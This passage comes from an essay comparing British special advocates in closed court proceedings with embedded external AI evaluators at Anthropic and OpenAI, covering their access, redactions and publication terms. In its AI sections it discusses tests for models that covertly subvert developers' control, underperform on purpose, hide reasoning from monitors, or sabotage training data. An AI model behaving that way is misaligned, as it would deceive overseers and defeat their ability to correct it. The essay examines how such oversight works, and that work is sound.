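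Twelve years later, Ouseley had found one case under the 2013 Act in which special advocates called expert witnesses, and the claimants lost. He knew of no closed hearing in which any other kind of witness had given evidence for a claimant. None of his 20 recommendations dealt with access to experts.

This lack of expertise matters a great deal in arguments about secrecy. Helen Mountfield, the third special advocate at the 2010 session, said special advocates could not challenge a claim that disclosure would damage national security. The government usually made that claim about a whole class of information, such as the fact that it could intercept a certain kind of message, so the details of the case hardly mattered. De la Mare said a special advocate could still try to show that the information was already public, perhaps because a foreign prosecutor had used it. The advocate could also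 ask for a gist, but it might be so vague that it only added to the client's frustration.

Judges gave great weight to the intelligence agencies' views on these questions, and the special advocates usually lost. De la Mare said that some categories of information were plainly sensitive and no good special advocate wasted time on them, but that a substantial amount of borderline material could safely be disclosed. He added that the agencies would certainly disagree. Without an independent expert, a judge has little basis for deciding which side is right.

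### Late disclosure, and what happened after *AF (No 3)*

Special advocates told Ouseley that government lawyers tended to withhold whole documents and wait for the special advocate to propose which parts could be disclosed to the client. This does more harm than an ordinary delay, because by the time those parts are disclosed, the client can no longer discuss them freely with the special advocate. In cases with many documents, the government might ask for more than a year to complete disclosure.

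The government blamed special advocates for making too many requests. Ouseley said he could not tell who was at fault and recommended formal guidance to encourage earlier disclosure and fewer pointless requests. The government accepted the idea.

The 2010 session took place eight months after *AF (No 3)* had set the minimum disclosure required in control order cases. In one of Mountfield's cases, the government wrote that it would review its evidence and consider what to disclose. De la Mare met a different attitude, which he summed up as "You make the running". In his case, the minister dropped the order only after the special advocates had reviewed all the evidence and argued over what had to be disclosed.

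Ministers dropped two of the three control orders that the House of Lords had considered and were still trying to keep the third. McCullough knew of only one control order that had survived a challenge since the ruling.

De la Mare explained why some orders were harder to defend than others. A few cases rested on one main allegation, which the government could often disclose without revealing the evidence for it. He suspected that most were "mosaic" cases, built from many small pieces of intelligence. Each piece was an allegation that the person might need to know about, and when a judge ordered the minister to disclose one, the minister withdrew it instead. The person saw nothing happen for months. Then either the order survived on the remaining allegations or the minister gave it up, and the person might never learn what had been withdrawn.

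The committee's chair, Andrew Dismore, wondered whether the two abandoned orders had been necessary. Their withdrawal doesn't settle that, because a minister might sensibly decide that protecting an informer mattered more than restricting one suspect. But it does show that the ruling gave special advocates new leverage, and that they could win a case while their client learned almost nothing.

People whose orders stayed in force also sometimes learned little about the case against them. Mountfield thought the Home Office was disclosing only headline allegations, such as involvement in terrorist fundraising, without the dates and places that the Strasbourg court had described. Some judges ordered a little disclosure first, and more only if the person could not respond to it. McCullough doubted it was fair to make people answer part of the case before they had seen everything they were entitled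 to see.

### Evidence that never reaches the advocate

A special advocate can test only the evidence that the government hands over, much as METR could not vouch for company documents it never saw. The government must disclose material that helps the other side, but a special advocate may have no way to tell when the file is incomplete.

Special advocates sometimes discover problems in the government's evidence by luck. In 2006 the government's evidence about a passport in the case of a man known as MK conflicted with its evidence in the case of another man, Abu Doha. A special advocate noticed because he happened to be working on both cases. Two different lawyers would probably have missed the contradiction, since neither could have seen the other's papers or discussed them. In *Al-Libi*, Mr Justice Chamberlain confirmed that special advocates had used what they learned in one case to expose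 a failure of disclosure in another.

The government's vetting makes such luck less likely, because it can exclude the lawyers who are most likely to spot a contradiction. Before a special advocate takes a case, officials run a "taint check" to see whether the person knows secrets from earlier work that they might let slip to the new client. Special advocates complained to Ouseley that the results seemed inconsistent, even capricious, and that they were given no reasons. He accepted that the risk was genuine but thought the check need not be automatic. The government insists on it for every appointment.

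*Al-Libi* shows how badly things can go when a special advocate does use material from an earlier case. The claimant, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, alleges that Britain's intelligence agencies were complicit in his torture by the CIA. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had worked on a similar claim by another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, which settled in July 2025. She still had her files from that case, although she had twice asked for someone to collect them. She openly used them to argue that the government should search more widely for relevant documents. Government lawyers discussed the earlier case with her, and in December the judge ruled in her favour.

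Lawyers for the intelligence agencies then pressed for the files. Toney said she might ask the judge for permission to keep them until the next hearing. On 20 January 2026, three government employees went to her chambers while she was out, about an hour after emailing her. One was on the legal team acting against her client. They looked through her safe, took the files and her notes, and deleted a folder from her secure laptop. Agency lawyers had meanwhile discussed reporting her to her vetting officer or her professional regulator.

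The judge found there had never been any basis for suggesting that Toney acted improperly. He did not find that the agencies had an improper motive, since they had general security reasons for wanting the documents back. The files went into tamper-proof bags and no opposing lawyer read them, but the judge called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". The head of the government's legal service apologised for a "collective failure", and Toney got her papers back after a hearing in February.

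The judge still ruled against her client on a point of law, holding that a special advocate may not use closed documents from one case in another without permission from the court or from whoever supplied them. He said he did not mean to stop special advocates from exposing failures of disclosure, and that he would certainly have given Toney permission. But a special advocate who notices a contradiction may now have to ask the government or a judge before using it.

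In Canada, the evidence against Mohamed Harkat included information from a secret informer. In 2009, government lawyers told the judge that the intelligence service had not disclosed polygraph (lie detector) results that cast doubt on the informer's truthfulness. Harkat's special advocates had been assessing the informer without them. Polygraphs are unreliable, so the results did not prove that the informer had lied, but they were an obvious reason to ask more questions. The judge opened the informer's file to the special advocates. He later accepted that the intelligence officers had not meant to conceal the results, but the omission had left the special advocates just as poorly informed as deliberate concealment would have.

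Surveillance applications in the United States usually have no special advocate. When the FBI wants to monitor a suspected foreign agent inside the country, it applies to a secret court that normally hears only from the government. In December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Horowitz's office then examined a sample of 29 other applications and reported in March 2020 that the FBI could not find the supporting file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements, averaging about 20 each. Most were minor, and the Justice Department later judged only a handful to be material.

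A special advocate might have prevented some of these errors, particularly where the FBI had left out facts in Page's favour. But Horowitz's staff found the errors by comparing the applications with the FBI's own records, and a special advocate would have needed those records to do the same. No comparable count seems to exist for British closed cases, so nobody knows whether special advocates have kept the error rate lower.

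### Lost judgments and missing staff

Lawyers normally rely on earlier rulings, but a special advocate may not know that a relevant closed ruling exists. While Parliament was debating the 2013 Act, ministers promised a searchable database of summaries of these rulings. Officials had sent a first version to the support office in November 2012, but the database lapsed after mid-2013. When Ouseley asked what had happened to it, the government did not know.

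The Royal Courts of Justice in London also had a library of closed judgments. Ouseley visited and found paper copies in a secure area for judges, with no summaries or search system. No special advocate, government lawyer or judge had ever used it.

Special advocates complained that government lawyers could cite closed judgments that the advocates had never heard of. Ouseley was not convinced that this had caused much unfairness, because the government lawyers had no working database either and relied on file searches and memory. Few of the judgments under the Act contained points of general use. He still thought that both sides needed a database quickly. In 2024 the government promised one database for summaries and another for full judgments, but warned that they would take time. It expected special advocates to use both only at the support office, whereas Ouseley had wanted the summaries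 to be available wherever the advocates were cleared to work.

By October 2015 special advocates were calling the staff shortage in their support office acute. Support improved in 2016, worsened again from late 2017, and recovered after June 2018. Training almost stopped during the five years that Ouseley reviewed, so new special advocates had to learn on the job. In Northern Ireland some special advocates had to travel to remote government sites to read the evidence. Money was one difficulty, and another was that many potential recruits did not want to undergo the most intrusive level of security vetting.

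The support office's staff also work for the Government Legal Department, which represents ministers in the same cases. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court accepted that an internal barrier kept the two apart, and Lord Mance said that any gap in it "would at once be brought to light". In January 2026, one of the three people who went to Toney's chambers came from the support office. The gap came to light only after her files had gone. Mr Justice Chamberlain said the office should have resisted the agencies' demands much more strongly.

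Eventually many special advocates stopped taking new cases. McCullough announced that he would do so in UK Human Rights Blog's *The Special Advocate* (2023). In April 2024, 25 special advocates, including 16 King's Counsel (senior barristers), told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments until the government dealt with the defects. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), they were most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. McCullough's reason, as quoted in the Law Gazette, was that poor support harmed excluded people, who might not even know it.

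The government published its response to Ouseley six weeks later, nearly six years after his review should have begun. It said it would act on 16 of his 20 recommendations. In *Washed-up*, McCullough (2024) called this profoundly disappointing because the promises on urgent matters had no dates or concrete steps. He said he would return only when the government had carried out the recommendations.

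Closed proceedings continued despite the refusal. Toney and a colleague took on al-Libi's case after the government applied for a closed procedure in May 2024. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) lists 13 new applications in the year to June 2025, 12 of them from ministers. The ministry also reported that the courts now had enough security-cleared staff to meet demand, but this refers to court employees, not the people who support special advocates.

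### The case for the system

Judges who work with special advocates tend to think well of them. In *Tariq*, the Supreme Court approved a Court of Appeal judge's remark that the system was "inherently imperfect" but that the judges who regularly used it had a high degree of confidence in it. Those judges see how well a special advocate cross-examines a witness and whether the argument changes the result, so their opinion is good evidence about that part of the work. It is weaker evidence about disclosure, because judges don't see the missing documents either.

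Ouseley reviewed both open and closed judgments and concluded that the 2013 Act was doing what Parliament intended. He found no case in which ministers had made an unfounded national security claim to hide misconduct. His terms of reference excluded the question of whether Parliament should have created the procedure at all, and in 2007 he had ruled that AF's hearing was fair, before the House of Lords set a stricter standard. But he criticised the government's inadequate support for special advocates as a significant defect in how the Act worked.

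His best argument was that without a closed hearing, the government would normally claim public interest immunity, as it did in the Thompson inquest, and the court could not consider the secret evidence. Courts would then reject some good claims and uphold some bad ones. In 2019, Campaign Against Arms Trade won a Court of Appeal challenge to British arms exports to Saudi Arabia. Ouseley thought it clear that the group had needed the closed material to overcome the legal presumption that officials had acted properly. Martin Chamberlain, who had represented the group before he became a judge, also thought it would probably have lost without a closed procedure.

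The government made a similar case in its 2024 response, arguing that closed procedures let claims go ahead that might otherwise be impossible and so help judges hold ministers to account. The arms case supports this, as does Toney's success on disclosure, at least until officials took her files. These wins show that a skilled special advocate with the right documents can make a real difference, so it matters a great deal when the documents or the support are missing.

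### What a better gist would cure

In a Society of Conservative Lawyers publication, McCullough distinguishes unfairness built into closed procedures from unfairness the government could avoid by supporting special advocates properly. A better gist would help mainly with the first kind.

Giving the client the gist of the allegations would help most with the rule limiting communication between client and special advocate, because a client who knows the time and place of an alleged meeting can explain it without hearing anything more. The client's ordinary lawyers could also look for witnesses or hire an expert to answer that allegation in open court. If the client received the gist before the special advocate saw the closed material, the two could discuss it freely. The special advocate still could not give tactical advice based on the closed evidence, and would still have no expert to examine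 the intelligence itself.

A gist would not fix lost judgments, poor training or the removal of a special advocate's notes by officials. Fixing those problems requires money, staff and a support office independent of the other side.

A gist would not fix incomplete disclosure either, because whoever writes it can summarise only what is in the file. An accurate summary of the file that Harkat's special advocates had in early 2009 would not have mentioned the polygraph. A detailed gist might occasionally prompt the client to point out that something is missing, but a client is unlikely to know what tests an intelligence service has given its informers. Finding that kind of omission takes someone who can search the original records.

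## What may evaluators inside AI companies see and publish?

Evaluators of AI models have rarely been able to search a company's original records either. For years they mostly tested finished or nearly finished models, and the company often had final say over what they published. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, some of whom secured the right to tell the public how the company had limited their work. The companies still decide most of what these evaluators see and can remove evidence from their reports.

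### From finished models to embedded teams

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what evaluators typically received. For GPT-5, they could use early versions, some with fewer safeguards, and see selected internal test results. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, to look for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running the tests themselves, because few had the infrastructure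 to run them.

The same post included excerpts from OpenAI's contracts. An evaluator needed written approval before publishing its research. Anything an unreleased model produced was confidential, and so were the terms of the contract. One excerpt ended the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR and Apollo Research published reports under this system. But the excerpt on approval set no limit on OpenAI's reasons for refusing, and an evaluator who had to keep the contract secret could hardly warn readers about its terms.

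METR had more freedom in publishing its *Frontier Risk Report* in early 2026. It sent the participating companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to ask for their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with companies and that this had affected the design of the exercise. For example, it had offered participants a "silent exit option", so readers of the report can't tell whether any company withdrew.

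Good publication terms don't help much if evaluators get access too late. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught incidents like the hacking of Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

### The promises of September 2026

That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company should give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would check whether the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the team to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and promised that Anthropic would provide this access whatever other companies did.

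Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Public concern was high because details of the Hugging Face attack had recently come out. The open letter that AI Evaluator Forum published six days later also cited posts by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

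The letter's signatories wanted evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. They also wanted each company to admit several organisations and let them report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

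OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. It wanted evaluators to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately, and to check whether staff had kept to the conditions in them. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles also gave companies time to fix a problem before an evaluator published it. That delay makes good sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less for a finding about past conduct, which the company can't go back and fix.

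Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promised, by Anthropic's account, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, this promise is much weaker than what Amodei and Altman had offered, since a company could arguably comply by hiring someone to test a finished model. When OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz thought the agreements plausibly did fulfill the accord, but he took OpenAI's silence about the pledge as a sign that the company was backing away from it.

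### The five agreements

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and had begun talks with Hugging Face. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

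| Agreement | People and time | Subject | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | A METR team; Amodei had promised "ongoing" access | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how far AI is speeding up its research | The private version of a risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
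| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers a single training run | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
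| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers who report mainly to OpenAI's own staff | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | The internals of models |

The table gives the terms as announced. In December Apollo complained that the scope of its pilot had narrowed, and OpenAI replied, so Apollo's entry may be out of date.

OpenAI's agreements limit what evaluators can investigate. METR can set its own priorities, but in the first phase only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive.) If staff mentioned a worrying result from another run, METR would need a new agreement to investigate it.

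Apollo is to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the claims are specific, outsiders can see exactly what Apollo confirmed or could not confirm. The claim about internal use will probably be the hardest to establish. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to behaviour that its monitors had flagged, but Apollo will also need records of unflagged behaviour to rule out attempts that the monitors missed.

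Goodfire's role is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also noted a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders much less of an independent check.

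### Payment, staff and appeals

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it free access to models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI pays Transluce no fee but covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer all its outside evaluators compensation that never depended on the results, though some declined it. These terms alone can't settle whether payment and selection affect an evaluator's findings.

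OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who handles its unreleased models. But special advocates complained that similar checks seemed capricious when officials gave no reasons. If OpenAI rejected a Transluce researcher, outsiders would want to know at least about the rejection and which of the three grounds it was based on.

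Transluce can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This may be one of the most useful terms in any of the agreements, because a list of refused requests shows readers where an evaluator wanted to look and could not. Knowing that the list will be published also gives a company some reason to refuse fewer requests.

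Transluce first raises disagreements about access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take them to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. It describes the committee as independent, and the committee may well be independent of the executives. But Transluce can't appeal to anyone outside OpenAI's structure, whereas a special advocate who loses an argument with the government can ask a judge to decide.

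### What a company can remove

Companies have given up some control over publication since 2025, though by different amounts.

| Terms | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, November 2025 | Any research publication, by withholding written approval | The terms of the contract were confidential |
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic, on older terms | The whole review, or any part of it | METR disclosed the veto and reported no redactions |
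| METR's November 2026 reports on Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | The conditions of the work, questions it could not assess and the effect of redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Requests that OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

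A company's veto over publication matters even when the company doesn't use it. In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated that Anthropic could have blocked publication but had made no redactions, and that their conclusions had not changed during Anthropic's review. They had started work before Anthropic announced the new arrangement and expected different terms in future. Their openness is reassuring about that one review, but readers can't judge from published reviews how companies use a veto, because they would probably never hear of a review that was blocked.

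Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask for confidential information to be removed, but not for a conclusion to be dropped simply because it is embarrassing. Suppose Apollo concluded that one stage of training had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the description of the training tasks, the number of examples and the transcripts, if these were confidential. Readers would then learn about the problem, but might not be able to tell how serious it was or whether Apollo had interpreted the evidence correctly.

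The protection for unfavourable findings is valuable, but it depends on the company's motive for redacting them. Evidence of a fault in training will nearly always contain something confidential about how the company trains its models. OpenAI could therefore have an honest reason to redact the evidence and also want it hidden because it is unfavourable, and an outsider could not tell which reason mattered more. An evaluator who has seen the passage can judge this better, so the right to comment on redactions is important.

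Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own work, including how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can assess them. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's consent to it as an essential part of the pilot. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on tests, internal use and detection, each listing the questions it could not assess. This right is a large change from the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, which required the evaluator to keep even the agreement secret.

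METR has already tested a similar right in its reports on Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. British ministers have the same difficulty with informers, but a court can make them disclose more or give up the order. Anthropic faced no such choice, and METR could only tell readers that the evidence was missing and describe it as well as it could.

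METR also made limited use of evidence that the public never saw. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Redaction rights therefore did not stop METR from publishing a conclusion awkward for Anthropic.

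### What staff tell an evaluator

The rule for conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish information based on what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitoring records. If it found one, it would have its own proof and could report the gap, subject to any redactions. If the records did not show whether the system was off, Apollo could ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but could not publish the engineer's account.

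This rule has reasonable arguments in its favor. An employee may be mistaken or only partly informed, and outsiders can later hold the company to a formal statement. Staff may also speak more openly if their casual remarks won't appear in a public report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has a process for providing statements about things evaluators learn informally.

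The rule works worst where interviews are most useful. Staff can tell an evaluator that people routinely ignore a written policy, or that a manager discouraged someone from reporting a problem. Such things often leave no record, so the company may be the only one that can confirm them, and it has an obvious reason not to. Readers could learn a little from a refusal to attest, but not much, because OpenAI should also refuse to attest to a false claim. How much they learned would depend largely on whether Apollo could say what OpenAI had refused to attest to, or only that it had refused.

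Apollo can also talk freely only to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the Apollo team, Apollo has to involve the company before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI points out that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. That helps when Apollo knows whom it wants to ask, but it helps much less when an employee wants to raise a concern without the company knowing. Special advocates had a related problem, since any message to their client's lawyers normally passed through the government first.

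### Results that go only to the board

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but under its agreement it may not publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore cover only models that OpenAI has released.

That leaves out the internal use of unreleased models, which was part of Apollo's case for embedded evaluators. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator could discover that OpenAI's tests fail to detect deception in a more advanced internal model, and the public would not see that result. Transluce could report the weakness only if it also appeared in a released model. Otherwise, the public report might look more reassuring than the evidence as a whole.

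The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is supposed to fill part of this gap. Transluce will give the committee its unredacted findings, which the committee can compare with the public report to see what OpenAI asked Transluce to leave out. An executive who wanted to keep a serious finding from the public would have to answer to directors who had read it. This is close to what Brundage and colleagues proposed, except that Transluce's published terms don't mention a regulator.

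How much this should reassure outsiders depends on what the committee does, which they may not be able to see. Directors can demand an explanation or press for changes, but they may also share OpenAI's interest in avoiding bad publicity. Outsiders would learn more if the committee at least confirmed that it had read the full report and found nothing in the redactions that made the public version misleading. The terms Transluce has published don't require the committee to confirm either.

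### Is it "employee-like" access?

OpenAI's critics say the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said that colleagues "help you find your blind spots" and that an ordinary employee would not be limited to approved co-workers.

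OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside evaluators, said OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing important safety claims.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The material in Apollo's agreement goes well beyond what a company would show an ordinary tester, and an evaluator checking one well-defined claim may not need every internal message. But such access isn't "employee-like", and Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The lack of Slack access is a more serious limit than it may sound. Official documents describe what employees are supposed to do, while their messages may show what they actually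 did, including on matters no evaluator thought to ask about.

Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's voluntary agreements and thought it had chosen credible partners, but he said the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped the pilots would lead to something better. That hope has some support in Transluce's case, because it and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, although they have not settled the details.

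Anthropic's arrangement also has critics, who are less concerned with the amount of access. Gyges argued in September, before the arrangement had begun, that METR was too close to Anthropic socially, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could take away. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's criteria require that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess, which addresses financial conflicts of interest but not friendships.

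The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors holds for their access but not for their authority, because a bank can't ask its supervisors to leave when it dislikes their report. METR's November reports show that an evaluator without legal powers can publish an unwelcome judgement, but not what would happen if Anthropic decided to end the evaluator's access.

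## What could readers check in the reviews published so far?

METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR saw non-public material for all five. The terms of the reviews changed over time, as did how much METR told readers about its evidence, so comparing the reviews helps show how useful different kinds of disclosure are.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic had considered whether these models might act on their own goals in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. It examined nine ways this could happen and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It based this conclusion on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that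 took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk was low but did not accept all of Anthropic's reasoning.

### What METR received

A small team at METR began its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic sent it a full draft of the report and a copy with the proposed redactions. METR also received a draft review by an internal Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments, sample data from earlier tests of the Claude 4 models, and the evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds for autonomy. The METR team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research about what it had seen when testing an early version of Opus 4.

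This list shows that METR worked mainly from material that Anthropic chose or supplied on request. Nothing in it suggests that METR could search the company's records itself. METR briefly considered testing Anthropic's monitoring systems on its own examples of misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely match what the systems were meant to detect. That may well have been the right decision, but it meant that METR had to judge the systems largely on Anthropic's evidence.

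### The assurance checklist

Early in the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist". METR lists the assumptions its conclusions will depend on, and the company says whether it can confirm each one and briefly explains its answer. METR first tried this with OpenAI when evaluating GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading.

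METR published the list of assumptions it put to Anthropic. They included the following:

- Nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability.
- The model had no surprising feature, unknown to METR, that would substantially change what it could do.
- Anthropic had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought.
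- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests, even in earlier versions.
- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

The assumption about the chain of thought shows why such a list is useful. If a company penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions deceiving people, the model may stop deceiving people or may only stop writing about it. An evaluator who finds nothing alarming in the chain of thought therefore needs to know whether the company has trained the model this way.

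Readers can see exactly what METR asked in the checklist, which Anthropic completed. They know very little about what METR learned, because it could not publish the answers or say which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed.

One answer did become partly public. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the risk report and later published information on the subject in the system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. This is probably the best example in the review of what a privileged-access evaluator can add. It is also a reason for caution about attestations, since Anthropic seems to have given its first answer in good faith and corrected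 it only because METR asked a follow-up question.

METR also tried to check Anthropic's other answers. It asked the company to let employees read them, and it sought interviews with employees who had not yet read them, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic invited volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, which is more freedom than Apollo Research later had at OpenAI. But METR had interviewed only one employee by the time of publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that employee's beliefs and the company's answers.

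One interview is weak evidence about a whole company, and readers can see this because METR reported the number of interviews. If METR had written only that it checked the answers in staff interviews, that would have been accurate enough but sounded much more reassuring.

### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions as well as on the argument. METR assessed them in four ways.

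The test of *scope* concerned how much information Anthropic had removed, and what kind. METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one generation to the next, and how far its internal research had got. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers had some assurance that nothing was missing elsewhere in the text.

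For *justification*, METR agreed that all the redacted information fell under Anthropic's public reasons for redacting, which were the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. For *balance*, it weighed the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. It had the impression that publishing any of the passages would have done little for transparency or safety, or would have done harm.

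*Materiality* was about whether a redaction mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report. This is a little too narrow, because a redacted passage can also be the reason an evaluator agrees. In practice, METR applied the test more broadly and named the redactions that were material to its assessment of the report's claims.

The main redaction was an estimate of "effective compute", which is the computation a developer would need to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It therefore rises when a company improves its methods as well as when it buys more hardware. Anthropic had used the increase in effective compute from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to help rule out a dramatic jump in Opus 4's abilities. The other material redaction concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

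METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this information for the public. The final report said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase and some details about Opus 4.1, but left out the figures. METR thought the omission was appropriate, and disclosed that it had not been able to verify the estimates directly.

For the most important redactions, readers learned that the evidence existed and that METR had seen it, but not what it was. Under the standard in *AF (No 3)*, this is closer to a general assertion than to something a person could answer. Publishing a rough range might have let other researchers compare the estimate with public ones, perhaps without helping competitors much.

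The tests of scope and materiality are the most useful to outsiders, because they show where the gaps are and which ones to worry about. The other two tests mostly reflect the evaluator's opinion on whether the company behaved reasonably. METR is well placed to judge the benefit of publishing a safety argument, but it is less clear that a nonprofit evaluator can judge how much a competitor would gain from a detail about training.

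### Where METR disagreed

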